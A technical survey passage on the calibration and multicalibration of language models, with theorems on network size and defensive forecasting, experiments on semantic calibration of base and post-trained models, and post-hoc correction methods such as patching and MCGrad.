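As in the network-size theorem, no test of the permitted size has an advantage greater than ε against the returned network. If one did, it could be used to build a patch that fits into the next size and lowers the loss by more than ε²/(4k).

Starting at a random size makes a long search unlikely. By the same theorem's counting argument, the best loss can fall by ε²/(4k) or more at no more than 4k·ln V/ε² sizes. The procedure chooses from ten times that many sizes, so with probability at least 0.9 the first one works and two training runs are enough.

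### An example with ten characters

Let the tokens be the 26 letters and the space, so that V = 27, and let the tests be recurrent networks with up to 1,000 nodes that read k = 10 characters, which is about two words. Set ε = 0.1. Then:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Fall in loss that makes the procedure continue | 0.00025 nats per character |
| Sizes at which the loss can fall that much | at most about 13,200 |
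| Sizes from which the procedure chooses | about 132,000 |
| Nodes at the smallest of these sizes | about 3 trillion |
| Nodes at the largest | about 360 trillion |
| Permitted running time per character | more than 10^200,000 steps |

In general, for tests with up to ℓ nodes, the number of nodes is at most a constant times

k²(ℓ + k)/ε⁴,

for a fixed vocabulary. Halving ε multiplies this by 16. The length of the document doesn't appear, so the same network works for a page and for a book. Cao and Vempala also show that the nodes don't have to store extremely precise numbers. The number of bits per node needs to grow only in proportion to k³/ε⁴, apart from smaller terms, and this too is independent of document length. For k = 10 and ε = 0.1, k³/ε⁴ is ten million, while current transformers typically use 16 bits or fewer per number.

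The running time is exponential in k²/ε², up to logarithmic factors. This is a worst-case bound, and the best network of a given size may run much faster. But Cao and Vempala don't expect a general improvement, because some continuations, such as the prime factors of a large number, are easy to check but apparently very hard to produce. They suggest that a shortcut could replace the search through all continuations when the data has more structure.

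### What the restrictions mean for transformers

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, does a roughly fixed amount of computation per token for a given context, so it can't run the same layers 27^10 times before choosing a character. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to transformers directly, although part of its proof does. That part, the comparison of two model sizes, works for any family of models in which a slightly larger member can compute the patched model.

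For k = 1 this is plausible, because the patch only has to subtract a·d from the logit of each candidate token. With k = 2, an exact patch needs the model's predictions after every possible next token, which means 50,000 additional runs of the model for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. Particular patterns can take much less computation. To make a verb agree with its noun, a model only has to store whether the noun was singular, and a few extra nodes may be enough for that. So for transformers, the argument supports a guarantee against tests whose answer a slightly larger transformer could predict. It gives no reason to expect a transformer to pass every small test of a long calculation or a proof.

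The assumption of exact minimization matters more for passages than for single tokens. If training ends δ nats per token above the minimum, the same proof gives a tolerance of

√(ε² + 4kδ).

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, this is 0.12 for one token, 0.22 for ten and 0.64 for a hundred. Cao and Vempala also leave open how much training text it takes to get close to the minimum expected loss.

One result in their paper holds for every architecture and training method. If a model's expected loss is within δ nats per token of the entropy of real text, no test of k tokens, however large, has an advantage above √(kδ/2). For δ = 0.002 and k = 10, the limit is 0.1. For k = 1,000 it is 1, which no advantage can exceed anyway. This bound requires the model to be close to the true distribution of text, whereas the main theorem requires only that a slightly larger network couldn't achieve much lower loss.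 We also can't calculate δ from a trained model's loss alone, because we would need to know the entropy of real text.

The guarantee also assumes that generation starts from a prefix of real text. When a language model writes a thousand tokens, nearly all of them follow text that the model wrote itself. A guarantee for k = 10 covers the first ten tokens after a real prefix but not the next ten, because by then the context includes the model's own output, which may contain an error that is rare in real text. Extending k to a thousand would cover the whole answer, but the bound on running time would then involve V^1000. Even for the first ten tokens, the guarantee holds only on average over prefixes from the training distribution, and users write prompts with different frequencies.

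*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when a model generates a whole text by continuing its own output. It measures the squared Hellinger distance between the true distribution of whole texts and the model's. If this distance is small, the average of any quality score between 0 and 1 is nearly the same for generated and real text. When the model class contains the true distribution, minimizing log loss on enough data makes the distance small, and the bound on the distance doesn't get worse as texts get longer.

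When the class of models doesn't contain the true distribution, errors can grow with the length of the text. Rohatgi and colleagues construct classes in which some model has a squared distance of at most ε² from the truth, but minimizing log loss selects one whose squared distance is of order ε²H for texts of H tokens, capped at a constant. For example, with ε² = 0.0001 and a thousand tokens, the selected model's squared distance is of order 0.1. They also prove that any method that minimizes a sum of losses on single tokens can do worse than the best model in the class by a factor proportional to H, so replacing log loss with another single-token loss doesn't solve the problem. A different estimator avoids the growth, but it is impractical to compute.

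This doesn't contradict Cao and Vempala's theorem, because the two results rest on different assumptions. Rohatgi and colleagues consider a fixed class of models and compare whole texts with no limit on the test. Cao and Vempala let the network grow until the loss nearly stops falling, and they limit both the test and the length of the passage. A language model in use resembles Rohatgi and colleagues' setting in that its size is fixed and it writes long texts.

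### Constructing an indistinguishable generator directly

Another approach is to choose the tests first and construct probabilities that pass them. *Defensive Generation* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) does this with an online procedure. At each step, the procedure receives the text so far and outputs probabilities for the next token before seeing the real one. The guarantee holds even if the data follows no fixed distribution and an adversary chooses every token.

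The method builds on defensive forecasting, which Vovk and others developed in 2005. With two outcomes, the procedure starts each forecast by computing a score S(v) for every probability v it could announce. The score is positive if past forecasts in similar situations were too low on balance, and negative if they were too high. If S(v) = 0 for some v, the procedure announces that v. If S is positive everywhere it announces 1, and if S is negative everywhere it announces 0. In each case S(v)·(y − v) is at most zero whether the outcome y is 0 or 1, so the new error never reinforces the old ones. The accumulated error after T steps is then of order √T, and the average error is of order 1/√T. Farina and Perdomo extend this to many outcomes, with a running time that is nearly linear in T.

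In their language example, the tests are all linear functions of an embedding, a list of numbers with which an already trained network represents the text so far. For every such test, the average difference between the real tokens and the announced probabilities is at most

4‖h‖ · √(G/T),

where ‖h‖ is the size of the test's weights and G is the largest squared length of an embedding. If both are 1, the bound is 0.04 after 10,000 tokens and 0.004 after a million. This covers infinitely many tests at once, without a search for the one that currently fails. Farina and Perdomo's general result also allows tests that take the announced probabilities as input, as multicalibration requires.

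Unlike Cao and Vempala's theorem, this one comes with an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the number of possible outcomes. But its language example only covers predicting one token at a time from real preceding text. To cover passages of k tokens, we would have to treat each of the V^k possible passages as a separate outcome. The guarantee also depends on how the algorithm chooses its forecasts, so it doesn't carry over to a model trained by minimizing log loss.

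## Which probabilities over its own answers does a language model get right?

Cao and Vempala's theorem covers networks that can run through every possible continuation before writing a token, which no language model does. A narrower claim about ordinary models is easier to test. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled many answers to each question from language models and checked whether the share of samples that agree on an answer matches the chance that it is right. They predicted a match only where the model can compute the distribution of its answers before it starts writing, because otherwise it can't apply the patch that would correct its confidence.

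### Sorting answers by meaning

A model asked for the capital of France may write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". The probability of any one of these strings depends partly on phrasing, so it is a poor measure of the model's confidence in Paris. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore define a collapsing function B, which maps a question and a written answer to one of K classes. If B sorts answers by meaning, all three strings fall into the same class. The probability of a class is the total probability of the strings in it.

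The semantic confidence on a question is the probability of the most likely class. If 35 of 50 sampled answers mean Lyon and 15 mean Paris, the estimated confidence is 0.7. A model is B-calibrated if, for each v, the most likely class matches the reference answer on a fraction v of the questions with confidence v. When B sorts answers by meaning, the paper calls this semantic calibration.

The definition covers only the most probable answer. If a model gives 70% to one answer and splits the rest between two others, B-calibration doesn't test how the remaining 30% is split. A stricter version would test all the probabilities together, but Nakkiran and colleagues don't expect training to achieve it, because the family of possible corrections is too large to learn from data. So semantic calibration doesn't guarantee that the probability is accurate for an answer the model rates as unlikely.

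### A patch for whole answers

Suppose that on the questions where a model's confidence is 0.7, its leading answer is right 60% of the time. A patch can multiply the probability of every string in the leading class by 0.64 and rescale, which lowers the confidence to 0.6. The log loss on these questions falls by the same 0.0226 nats as in the earlier yes-or-no example, because the patch only moves probability from the leading class to everything else.

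In general, the patch multiplies the leading class's probability by e^{τ(v)}, where v is the confidence and τ is any function with values between −1 and 1. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly B-calibrated if and only if no patch of this form lowers its expected log loss. The theorem holds for every model, collapsing function and data distribution. It applies the equivalence between calibration and local loss optimality to whole answers. An approximate version covers models that are only close to calibrated.

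### What the model must compute before it answers

Like Cao and Vempala's patch, this one has to act through next-token probabilities. For each candidate token, the patched probability is proportional to

old probability × (1 + (e^τ(v) − 1) · g),

where g is the chance that the answer will end up in the leading class if the model writes this token next. Both v and g describe the model's own behavior, so computing them doesn't require the right answer.

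Suppose a model has to name the birthplace of a minor composer, and 70% of its answers would be Lyon and 30% Paris. It may begin with the city or with "The", as in "The composer was born in Lyon". Lowering the confidence from 0.7 to 0.6 changes the first token as follows:

| First token | Old probability | Chance of ending with Lyon (g) | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Lyon" | 0.50 | 1 | 0.43 |
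| "The" | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| "Paris" | 0.20 | 0 | 0.27 |

If the model begins with "The", later applications of the formula reduce the chance of Lyon from 0.67 to 0.56, which brings the total to 0.6. The arithmetic is trivial given v and g, and for a question like this one, a network could plausibly compute both before the first token.

A mathematics problem that takes a page of working is different, because before the first step v depends on the results of calculations that the model hasn't done yet. Developers use chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before the answer, because it produces answers that the model couldn't give immediately. For the same reason, the model can't predict those answers well enough beforehand to correct its confidence in them.

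Only part of this argument is proved. The equivalence between calibration and the absence of a useful patch is a theorem, and so is the formula for tokens. But the formula shows only that a small circuit can represent the patch when v and g are available, not that training finds that circuit. The remaining step, that a base model has already made every improvement that is easy for it to learn, is an assumption. The network-size theorem proves something similar only for networks close to the minimum loss.

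The theory also assumes that the test questions come from the training distribution, but base models are trained on more than quiz questions. Nakkiran and colleagues suppose that pretraining data is broad enough for models to behave as if they had trained on each question set. They would expect this assumption to fail for TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

### Over 650 evaluations

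Nakkiran and colleagues tested Qwen, Mistral, Llama and Gemma models (their main text calls Gemma "Gemini") with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used four sets of open-ended questions: GSM8K (school word problems), OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition-style mathematics), TriviaQA, and SimpleQA (factual questions that were hard for OpenAI's 2024 models). Five worked examples at the start of each prompt led the model to answer in a word or phrase, in a full sentence or, for mathematics only, after a chain of thought.

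For each question they sampled 50 answers at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. They extracted the final answers with simple text processing where the format allowed it. Otherwise they used another language model, Qwen3-14B, to extract the answers and judge which of them agreed. They measured calibration with a smoothed version of the expected calibration error, calculated over up to 10,000 questions per set.

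Nearly all base models that answered directly, in a phrase or a sentence, were well calibrated on all four sets, even models with fewer than a billion parameters. Phrasing made little difference to calibration. The more accurate of these models were also no better calibrated than the others, which fits the theory, since a model that knows little can still give its guesses the right confidence.

The appendix reports errors for each model. These are the figures for three sizes of Qwen3 on OpenMathInstruct-2, where "tuned" means the version with post-training:

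| Model and answer style | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, short answer | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| Base, sentence | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.024 |
| Base, chain of thought | 0.230 | 0.203 | 0.202 |
| Tuned, short answer | 0.941 | 0.947 | 0.951 |
| Tuned, sentence | 0.490 | 0.507 | 0.504 |
| Tuned, chain of thought | 0.099 | 0.126 | 0.154 |

A model can have an error of 0.94 only if it is almost always certain and almost always wrong. The answer format may partly explain such an extreme result, so the row for sentences is probably a better guide to what post-training does. But the tuned models don't affect the comparison within the base models, where the same network has an error of about 0.02 when it answers immediately and about 0.2 when it reasons first.

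An error of 0.02 over a whole question set could still come from 20 points of overconfidence on a tenth of the questions. Nakkiran and colleagues note that calibration on several question sets at once is already a form of multicalibration, and argue that this requires the model to recognize which set a question belongs to. That is easy here, since a school word problem looks nothing like a trivia question. So the results cover four broad, easily identified groups, but not smaller groups within them.

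### Why reasoning made base models underconfident

On mathematics, base models were underconfident when they used a chain of thought. On GSM8K, the most common of the 50 sampled answers was nearly always right, but it often had only a modest lead. Suppose 60% of the chains reach the right answer and the rest make various slips. The most common answer among 50 samples is then right almost every time, but the semantic confidence is only 0.6. A patch that raised the leading answer's probability would lower the loss, but the model can't predict at the start of the chain which answer will lead.

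The drift that Cao and colleagues found in long generated texts may also contribute to this underconfidence, because extra randomness over a long calculation would make the final answers vary more and reduce the majority answer's share. The comparison between direct answers and reasoning doesn't separate the two explanations.

### What post-training changes

The theory's guarantees apply only to models trained on log loss. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to increase its reward, is the clearest example of training they don't cover. Suppose one answer to a question has a 60% chance of being right, another has a 40% chance, and a right answer earns a reward of 1. A model that samples the two answers in these proportions earns 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 on average, while one that always gives the first answer earns 0.6. Average reward is therefore highest when the model gives the first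 answer a probability of 1, whereas expected log loss is lowest when that probability is 0.6. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, a 2026 paper, tries to counteract this by adding a second reward meant to make agreement among the sampled answers track correctness.

Many of the tuned models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. The Qwen3 figures fit this pattern. With a chain of thought on OpenMathInstruct-2, the base models were underconfident and the tuned models were overconfident.

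A comparison of three related models gives a better idea of the cause. The first is the base model Mistral-7B, and the second is a version fine-tuned on example conversations, still with log loss. The third went through a further stage, direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favor the better of two answers. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. The theory predicts this, although the comparison covers only one line of models. Nakkiran and colleagues claim more broadly in their ICLR 2026 abstract that instruction-tuning procedures systematically break calibration, but their own comparison suggests that the choice of loss matters more than whether the training data consists of instructions.

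Post-training usually also introduces a chat template, the formatting that separates the user's messages from the model's replies. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, separated the two effects with six pairs of base and tuned models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They used multiple-choice questions and read the confidence directly from the probabilities of the letters A to D, so they measured the calibration of a single token. The average errors were:

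| Version and prompt | Average calibration error |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.06 |
| Tuned model, same prompt | 0.19 |
| Tuned model, chat template | 0.22 |

Most of the increase in error therefore came from the training, and only a little from the template. The increase also varied widely between families. The error rose from 0.06 to 0.11 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and from 0.06 to 0.42 for the smallest Gemma model. All six tuned models were more accurate than their base versions, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would miss the increase in error.

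Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that tuned models assign a higher probability to an answer being correct when it appears as their own. They put the same answer either in the model's reply or in the user's message, then asked the model whether it was correct. The probability of "true" was on average 16 points higher when the answer was in the model's reply. Since the question and answer were the same in both cases, at least one of the two confidences had to be wrong on average.

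### Predicting calibration without the right answers

Nakkiran and colleagues directly tested whether calibration depends on a model's ability to predict its own answers in advance. If it does, a LoRA adapter, which is a small set of extra parameters trained on top of the existing network, should be able to learn to predict those answers.

They sampled 50 answers from the model for each GSM8K question and reduced each one to its final number. They then trained the adapter to produce these numbers immediately after the question. For chain-of-thought answers, this means skipping the reasoning. The adapter learns what the model would say, right or wrong, so nobody needs an answer key. On 2,000 questions held back from training, the remaining gap is

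adapter's log loss on the model's answers − entropy of those answers.

The gap is the divergence between the model's actual answer distribution and the adapter's prediction of it. When the gap is near zero, the adapter can predict how often the model will give each answer.

They did this for five sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and all three answer styles, which gives 15 combinations. The calibration error was small where the gap was small. Both were large for the chain-of-thought combinations and for the smallest model answering in sentences.

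Fifteen points from one model family and one question set are weak evidence for a general mechanism. Most of the pattern comes from the contrast between reasoning and direct answers, but chains of thought are also longer, more accurate and more prone to drift, any of which could produce the same correlation. The small model answering in sentences is more informative, because it has a large gap and a large error without reasoning, but it is only one case. A stronger test would compare questions within a single style, to see whether a model is miscalibrated only on those whose answers the adapter can't predict.

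If the correlation holds up elsewhere, a developer could use the probe to find kinds of questions on which a base model's confidence is suspect, even where nobody knows the right answers. A small gap wouldn't be enough to show that the confidence is reliable, however, because the argument also assumes that the model was trained with log loss and that the questions are similar to its training data.

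### Evidence from 2026

The largest follow-up partly conflicts with the prediction about reasoning. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, collected 685,000 long answers to science and mathematics questions from 12 tuned and reasoning models. They found that agreement among the final answers was well calibrated even after many steps of reasoning. Other measures failed, including the confidence the models stated in words.

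Several differences in method make the two results hard to compare. Müller and colleagues drew 10 samples per prompt instead of 50 and used 250 questions from each set. For multiple-choice questions, they asked the model about each option separately, so it had to accept or reject a proposed answer instead of finding one. One of their main summaries is the correlation between confidence and accuracy, which would be perfect even for a model whose accuracy was always half its confidence, though they also report calibration plots in which confidence and accuracy are close. They left base models out of this experiment because these didn't follow the long tasks well enough, so the experiment can't show whether reasoning harms the calibration of base models.

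Accuracy may explain some of the disagreement. Nakkiran and colleagues observed that underconfidence tends to shrink as models approach perfect accuracy, because nearly all samples then agree on the right answer. Strong models now solve most school word problems. The theory gives a condition under which calibration should appear but allows it to arise in other ways, so calibrated reasoning doesn't refute it. Calibrated reasoning is still evidence against treating chain-of-thought reasoning as a reliable sign of miscalibration.

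Müller and colleagues also measured the probabilities of answer letters and found that many tuned models put nearly all the probability on one option. Among reasoning models, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral did the same, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 were calibrated about as well as base models or better. Müller and colleagues suspect that differences in training explain this split, but the developers haven't published enough detail to check.

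For commercial models, agreement between samples can be a very poor estimate of accuracy. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, drew 50 answers per question from five such models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Calibration errors ranged from 0.17 to 0.67 across three hard question sets. On SimpleQA, Claude Opus 4.6 had an average confidence of about 0.84 and an accuracy of 0.48. Base models were well calibrated on the same question set in the earlier experiments, which suggests that post-training causes the miscalibration, but these commercial models' base versions aren't public.

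Wang and colleagues also identify a bias in the 50-sample method. Picking the most common answer and measuring its share in the same samples tends to overstate that share, because an answer can lead partly by chance. If a model is evenly split between two answers, the leading one will have an average share of about 0.56 in 50 samples, instead of 0.5. They avoid this by choosing the answer on one half of the samples and measuring its share on the other half, which lowered the calibration errors by 0.006 to 0.020. This reduction is negligible next to an error of 0.5 but about as large as the errors of the best base models, so small differences among those models mean little.

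## Are trained models calibrated on subgroups, and does correcting them afterwards help?

Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) published the first broad study of calibration on subgroups, *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* They used five tabular datasets, on subjects such as income, credit card default and medical visits, plus two image datasets and two text datasets. For each dataset they defined 10 to 20 overlapping groups, such as Black women in the income data or comments containing the word "Muslim". Each group made up between 0.5% and about 80% of its dataset.

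Hansen and colleagues ran correction algorithms more than 40,000 times on over 1,000 trained models for tabular data, and another 1,700 times for images and text. The outcomes were all yes-or-no, and the main measure was the smoothed calibration error of the worst group. In a conference summary of the study, Hansen, Devic and colleagues explain that the uncorrected models could train on all the data, including the part that a correction would have used.

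These are the worst-group errors on the medical data, where the task is to predict whether a household makes at least ten medical visits:

| Model | Ordinary training | Patching | Game-based correction | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small neural network | 0.086 | 0.104 | 0.076 | 0.089 |
| Logistic regression | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.090 | 0.097 |
| Random forest | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.101 | 0.084 |
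| Decision tree | 0.166 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.186 |
| Support vector machine | 0.186 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.218 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.122 |

Here, "patching" means the algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues. The game-based methods are a later alternative. Isotonic regression ignores the groups and replaces each prediction with a non-decreasing function of that prediction, fitted to held-out data.

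No correction gave a statistically significant improvement for the first three models, which were already well calibrated overall. Correction greatly improved the other three. Results were similar on three of the other tabular datasets and with a second set of groups. The exception was a dataset of mortgage applications, where correction lowered the worst-group error by 0.03 to 0.07 even for the better models.

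This pattern roughly fits the theory. Logistic regression and neural networks minimize log loss, while support vector machines minimize a loss that isn't proper, and naive Bayes treats related pieces of evidence as if they were independent.

Oddly, all six models have the same error and the same accuracy in the patching column. The settings that Hansen and colleagues tried included one that used all the data for patching and none for training the original model. That setting probably gave the best result in every row. If so, the column shows that patching a constant prediction works better than using a badly calibrated model, but it doesn't show that patching repairs such a model.

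Even the good models, whose overall errors were about 0.02, had worst-group errors three or four times as large. Some of this difference is noise. In the credit data, for example, one group is 225 married people over 60, about 27% of whom default. Even the true probabilities would typically differ from the observed default rate in such a group by about 2 percentage points, and by more in the test set, which has fewer of these people. Picking the worst of many groups also favors groups whose errors are large by chance.

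### Images, text and weaker baselines

On images and text, patching lowered the worst group's error in five of six experiments. The error fell from 0.07 to 0.02 for a vision transformer that detects tumors in tissue images, and from 0.094 to 0.047 for a network that classifies Amazon reviews. The smallest improvement was for DistilBERT, a small language model fine-tuned to detect toxic comments, where the error fell from 0.06 to 0.043.

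Hansen and colleagues suggest that parts of these networks don't capture the groups well enough. That is hard to believe for the text data, where one word is often enough to identify a group. For DistilBERT, isotonic regression lowered the worst group's error to 0.032, further than patching did, without using the groups. So most of that error was probably general miscalibration. On the Amazon reviews, isotonic regression only reached 0.078, so an explanation that involves the groups is more plausible there.

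Jin and colleagues disagree with the conclusion that ordinary training is usually enough. In their experiments with tree ensembles, the uncorrected model had a higher multicalibration error than the corrected ones on five of six tasks. The exception was predicting commuting time. They also measured the smoothed calibration error of the worst group:

| Task | Ordinary training | Correcting group averages only | Tree ensemble |
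|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 0.291 | 0.169 | 0.089 |
| Income above $50,000 | 0.282 | 0.094 | 0.087 |
| Toxic comments | 0.119 | 0.071 | 0.025 |
| Age from a photograph | 0.111 | 0.048 | 0.021 |
| Income | 0.155 | 0.057 | 0.044 |
| Commuting time | 0.072 | 0.035 | 0.032 |

Much of the disagreement comes from the starting models. For the three tabular tasks, Jin and colleagues started from linear models. Their skin lesion network had a squared loss of 0.226, barely better than the 0.25 from always predicting 0.5. Correction lowered it to 0.148, so the network had been far from the minimum of its loss. The groups for this task also depended on details from patients' records, such as age and the location of the lesion, which a network can't always infer from a picture. The theorems don't cover groups that depend on information outside the input.

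Both studies fine-tuned DistilBERT on versions of the same toxic comments dataset, but the worst group's error was 0.06 in one and 0.119 in the other. The groups and data splits differed, but training details may matter as much as the choice of architecture.

### How the correction works on new cases

To correct a language model's confidence scores, a developer first collects answers from the model and labels each one right or wrong. The patching algorithm then rounds the scores to a grid of, for example, 20 values and computes the error for every combination of group and score. It first patches the combination with the largest product of mass and squared error.

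Suppose a coding model writes 1,000 answers and assigns a score of 0.8 to 60 Rust programs, of which only 30% work. Multiplying their share of the answers by the squared gap between the score and the success rate gives 0.06 × 0.5² = 0.015. If the model also assigns 0.8 to 300 Python programs and 75% of those work, their product is only 0.00075. The algorithm therefore starts with the Rust programs and changes their scores to 0.3.

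The original description of the algorithm doesn't explain how to treat cases that arrive later. *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All*, a 2024 paper on data augmentation, describes the usual solution, which is to save the patches in a list and apply them in order to each new prediction. A new Rust program with a score of 0.8 is then also corrected to 0.3, if the system can determine which groups the program belongs to.

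The labeled cases used for correction must usually be new to the model, because a network that fits its training data almost perfectly makes hardly any errors there for the algorithm to find. When Hansen and colleagues reused training data for correction, worst-group errors on the credit task rose by 0.05 to 0.1 for many models, but reuse did little harm on some other tasks.

Data held back for correction can't be used to train the model. For neural networks on the mortgage data, worst-group calibration error was lowest with 40% of the training data held back, while accuracy was highest with 10%. Holding back 40% instead of 10% reduced accuracy by about 2 percentage points.

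Overfitting is the other main problem. 77 groups and 20 score values make 1,540 combinations, many of which contain only a few cases. If ten answers share a combination and the true success rate is 70%, there is about a one in twenty chance that four or fewer are right. The algorithm may then correct an error that doesn't exist. Hansen and colleagues found that the results depended heavily on the algorithm's settings, and a full search of those settings took one or two hours for a single tabular model. They recommend trying isotonic regression first.

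Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024) propose several remedies in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*. Their algorithm patches all scores above or below a threshold, so each patch is based on more cases. It adjusts these scores with a fitted curve instead of a constant shift. It stops when the squared error on separate validation data no longer falls, or when the next patch would affect too few cases.

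On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, the plain algorithm lowered the average squared error of the original scores from 0.305 to 0.252, and the modified one lowered it to 0.225. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon attribute part of the difficulty to the rounding, which most of these algorithms repeat at every step.

### Correction at Meta

Meta uses multicalibration on a much larger scale, with a method described in *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025). Engineers supply features, such as a user's age and country, and the method searches for the groups itself. In each round, it gives the previous prediction and the features to a standard gradient boosting program, which fits decision trees to minimize log loss. It keeps adding rounds only while they lower the log loss on validation data. If the first round doesn't help, it leaves the original model unchanged.

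Using the previous prediction as a feature creates a particular risk of overfitting. Suppose 100 cases have a predicted probability of 0.001. They will most likely all have outcome 0, so a tree can lower the training loss by moving their predictions toward 0. If the event then happens in a new case, the log loss is very large. To prevent this, Tax and colleagues require a minimum for the sum of f(x)(1 − f(x)) over the cases in a leaf, because a minimum number of cases isn't enough. That sum is 25 for 100 cases with a prediction of 0.5, but only 0.1 for 100 cases with a prediction of 0.001.

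In live comparisons, MCGrad did significantly better than Platt scaling on 24 of 27 models. Platt scaling fits a logistic curve to the scores, with one slope and one offset for all cases. Across more than 120 models on another Meta platform, MCGrad improved log loss for 88.7% of them and expected calibration error for 86%.

These results are good evidence that ordinary training often leaves room for useful patches, but they don't show why. The original models may have been too small or imperfectly trained, or the data may have changed since training.

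### Confidence in a language model's answers

Most studies of language models take a score for how likely an answer is to be right and check its calibration on groups of questions or answers. Detommaso and colleagues form groups by clustering prompts with similar embeddings, or by asking a language model yes-or-no questions about each prompt, such as whether it concerns mathematics. They get their main score by asking the model whether its answer is correct and comparing the probabilities of "True" and "False".

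In *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, Liu and Wu (2024) had two chat models, Llama 2 7B Chat and Mistral 7B Instruct, write biographies of 8,541 people. They split each biography into claims and used a language model to check them. They sorted the people into 77 groups using Wikidata attributes, alone and in pairs. One of their scores for each claim was the share of additional biographies by the same model that contained it.

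In *Multicalibration for LLM-based Code Generation* (2025), Campos, Kuschnereit and Ulges collected about 171,000 programs from three post-trained models, recorded the average probability of the tokens in each output, and tested whether the program worked. They defined groups by programming language, length and complexity.

All three studies report squared calibration errors within groups. The square roots are easier to read, because they are typical gaps between score and success rate:

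| Group | Original score | Correction without groups | Correction with groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics questions in MMLU, average of four models (Detommaso and colleagues) | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Worst of 77 groups of people, Llama 2 (Liu and Wu) | 0.65 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Rust programs, Qwen3-Coder (Campos and colleagues) | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.19 |

For the ethics questions, nearly all of the improvement came from rescaling every score with the same two-parameter curve. The other two rows are stronger evidence for using groups. After Platt scaling, Liu and Wu's scores had a typical gap of 0.015 over the whole dataset, but 0.24 in the worst group. They describe the worst group's error as 263 times as large, which is the ratio of the squared errors. The gap itself is about 16 times as large.

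The best method in Liu and Wu's study was one of the simplest, logistic regression with an extra offset for each group. The offsets extend the balance property to every group. This guarantees only multiaccuracy, but the method also gave the lowest calibration error within the worst group. It improved individual scores more modestly, lowering the squared error over all claims from 0.152 with Platt scaling to 0.143.

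For code, plain patching did worse than Platt scaling in seven of eight combinations of model and benchmark, while Detommaso and colleagues' modified version did better in all eight. Grouping by programming language helped most, and grouping by complexity helped least.

The original scores in the table don't show that log-loss training failed. A program can consist of very probable tokens and still contain a bug, so the average token probability isn't an estimate of the chance that the program works. Next-token training also doesn't directly teach a model to estimate whether its own answer is correct. These studies measure how well someone can turn a signal into a probability, which is useful in practice but provides little evidence about the next-token probabilities.

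Post-training is a further complication, because Campos and colleagues used only post-trained models, as did Liu and Wu. Detommaso and colleagues included one base model, Mistral-7B-v0.1, but their main tables average it with three post-trained models. The 2026 paper *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* continues the approach of separately predicting how reliable a model's output is.

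### Calibration across languages

Multiple-choice questions come closer to the theory, because the probability of an answer letter is a next-token probability. In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used them to test eight model families, at sizes from 7 to 14 billion parameters, in more than 100 languages. These are their average calibration errors for four of the families on a translated version of MMLU:

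| Model family | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.046 | 0.231 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.158 | 0.212 |
| Qwen3 | 0.121 | 0.137 |
| Olmo 3 | 0.287 | 0.272 |

In seven of the eight families, calibration was better in English. The gap was smaller for Qwen3, whose training data covered 119 languages, than for Qwen2.5, whose data covered 29. On another test, which covered 122 languages, Llama 3's squared error tended to be higher for languages rarer on the web. But the relationship is loose. Llama 3's calibration error was only 0.08 in Yoruba, where its accuracy was close to guessing, but 0.42 in Chinese. Its accuracy in Chinese was 23%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the prompt format may have caused a problem.

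Language is an especially informative group because even a tiny auditor can distinguish Hindi from English, and correcting each language separately would also be simple. Zhou and colleagues computed probabilities from the network's inner layers and found that, for most languages other than English, a layer shortly before the last was better calibrated than the last, so the network already contained a better confidence estimate.

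Zhou and colleagues' results don't establish that training stopped well short of the minimum loss. Errors this large would be strong evidence of that if a base model made them in a language that made up much of its training data. But Zhou and colleagues attribute the pattern partly to post-training that concentrated on English, and exam questions in a rare language make up a minute share of the training data. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, a 2026 paper, also finds that calibration varies by language, but offers no general remedy.

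### What would test the size theorem

A large error on a named group shows that a model isn't multicalibrated, but small errors on twenty named groups don't show that it is, because other groups remain unchecked. Hansen and colleagues chose groups that they thought people would want to protect, and excluded any with less than 0.5% of the data. Detommaso and colleagues went slightly further by correcting scores using a model's annotations and then testing the corrected scores on the exam's own topics. But those topics are also broad and easy to name, while the network-size theorem also covers groups that nobody has a word for.

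Hansen and colleagues discuss that theorem and note that small networks could determine membership in the study's groups. Their networks for tabular data were fairly well calibrated on the groups despite having only three or four layers. However, these experiments didn't systematically vary the sizes of the model and the auditor.

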